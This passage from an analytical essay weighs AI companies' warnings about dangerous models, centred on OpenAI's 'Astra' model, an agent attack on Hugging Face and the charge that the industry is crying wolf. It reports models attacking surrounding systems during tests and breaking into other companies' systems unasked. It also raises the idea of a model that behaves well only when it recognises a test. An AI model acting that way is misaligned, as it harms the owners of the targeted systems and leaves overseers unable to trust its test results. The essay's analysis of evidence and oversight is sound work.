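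These quantities are still much easier to estimate than a foreign president's intentions, because OpenAI can run the withheld model in a closed environment. It could give the model a random sample of the tasks that users gave GPT-6 Astra and count how often each model exceeded its permissions. OpenAI already has similar tests, built after the July attack, which tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving very hard tasks. Without its usual safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

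OpenAI also says that tests it ran afterwards show the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Outside reviewers should check counterfactual claims like this by repeating the tests. Even then, a sample of ordinary tasks may contain none of the rare situations that would cause the worst damage. A low estimate of the harm avoided would therefore not show that OpenAI was wrong to shelve the model, since it had to decide before it could know how the model would behave in millions of tasks.

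### Whether AI companies and researchers are crying wolf

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger gave his estimate in support of Coxon. In early October Coxon told New York City's council that AI companies were extremely reckless, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Cựu nhân viên OpenAI cảnh báo các hãng AI không kiểm soát*. He cited the Hugging Face attack and said similar incidents could do more harm as models became more capable.

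Several commentators replied that the industry was crying wolf. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, argued that the industry had warned for years of mass unemployment and loss of control, and that none of these warnings had come true. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wrote that most predictions by people who work in AI had been wrong, and that working in the industry made their predictions less reliable. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, feared that people whose leaders constantly lie to them will become unable to tell truth from falsehood.

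It is too early to make this charge against the warnings that caused the dispute, because the periods they cover have months or years left to run. Jones's list of earlier failures also includes Bill Gates's promise to end spam and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for a virtual world. These failures are good reasons to distrust the industry's promises, but they were not failed warnings. The claim that fears of lost control had come to nothing was also out of date by October 2026. In August, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests.

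Those incidents confirm part of what the warnings claimed, that agents can break into real systems and sometimes do so when nobody has asked them to attack those targets. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called such incidents early warning shots, according to Rai, but said that current systems were not yet capable of damage on the scale he feared. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, blamed the attack on poor human supervision and on an amount of computing power that only OpenAI had. If he is right, better supervision might prevent many such incidents, though OpenAI's failure to supervise its agents made the warnings seem plausible.

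Other critics emphasise money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) similarly argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves huge investment. Critics call this "criti-hype".

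A commercial motive makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose a product has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an impartial expert would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous products and 10 per cent of safe ones. The expert's warning would raise the chance of danger to 50 per cent. If a company that profits from alarm would warn about 90 per cent of dangerous products and 60 per cent of safe ones, its warning would raise the chance only to 14 per cent. Listeners should discount the company's statements heavily and look for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

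One such kind of evidence is what someone gives up by issuing a warning. Coxon gave up his job, although he had been there only four months, and he gained a great deal of attention. OpenAI delayed parts of its work on Astra, which it would have had little reason to do for publicity alone, but it released the model two days after calling it Critical. If silence about a danger is taken as a cover-up and disclosure as boasting, nothing a company does could count against the sales-pitch theory. A fairer test would be whether companies warn about faults that make their products look bad, such as false answers, as readily as they warn about abilities that make those products look powerful.

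The number of people giving a warning can also be misleading. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that Coxon's claims were not new, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described such dangers in a 2014 book. If ten researchers fear extinction because they accept the same argument, their ten warnings provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of sceptics who repeat the sales-pitch argument.

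Commentators also disagree about which problems the warnings draw attention away from. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says that the press's obsession with doomsday hides American regulators' failure to protect the public. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that Khlaaf is more worried about unreliable AI in nuclear operations, which engineers can assess. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants developers to slow down so that society can prepare. The specialists in the WIRED article disagreed about the future, but most thought safeguards were not keeping up with the technology. Stricter testing and public reports of incidents would help with the dangers each side emphasises.

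The critics' best point is that many of the warnings are too vague for anyone to check whether they come true. A researcher who says that AI could kill everyone, without saying how or what would happen first, gives the public no way to check whether the researcher deserves its trust. OpenAI's warning about Astra's hacking abilities was much easier to check because it named an ability, a definition and a model. No one knows whether the public is tiring of the warnings. Jones and Hendershott offer no measurements, and in the storm studies people who lost trust in a source did not always stop protecting themselves.

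### Where the comparison with an enemy breaks down

An AI developer that warns about its own model can stop training it, restrict it or never release it, whereas an intelligence service that warns of an invasion can't withdraw the enemy's forces. This control gives the developer better means of preventing harm, but also a stronger reason to decide that its safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI released Astra, it judged both the model's danger and its safeguards, and it stood to earn money from the release. The case for outside review is therefore stronger than in most military cases, where the intelligence service doesn't profit from the enemy's army.

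A quiet period also means something different with AI. If Toria's army does nothing for a month, it may be waiting for Marland to relax, but an AI system that cannot yet carry out an attack isn't waiting for anything. Criminals who want to misuse a model, however, can wait until its developer loosens the safeguards, just as a terrorist can wait for a public alert to lapse. A model could create the same problem if it recognised tests and behaved well only in them. Its good results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and testers would need to make tests hard to tell from ordinary use.

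Finally, an intelligence service has a clear reason to end its warning when an army goes home. An ability that one AI model has will probably be present in the next one, and other companies may soon match it, so the danger is more likely to fall because defences improve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist cited by Mediafax, expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over security specialists, who need time to adapt. If he is right, a warning about hacking could end once defenders have used similar models to find and repair the flaws. A warning about biology may never reach that point, because people can't repair their immune systems as they repair software. Its safeguards therefore need to be cheap enough to keep permanently.
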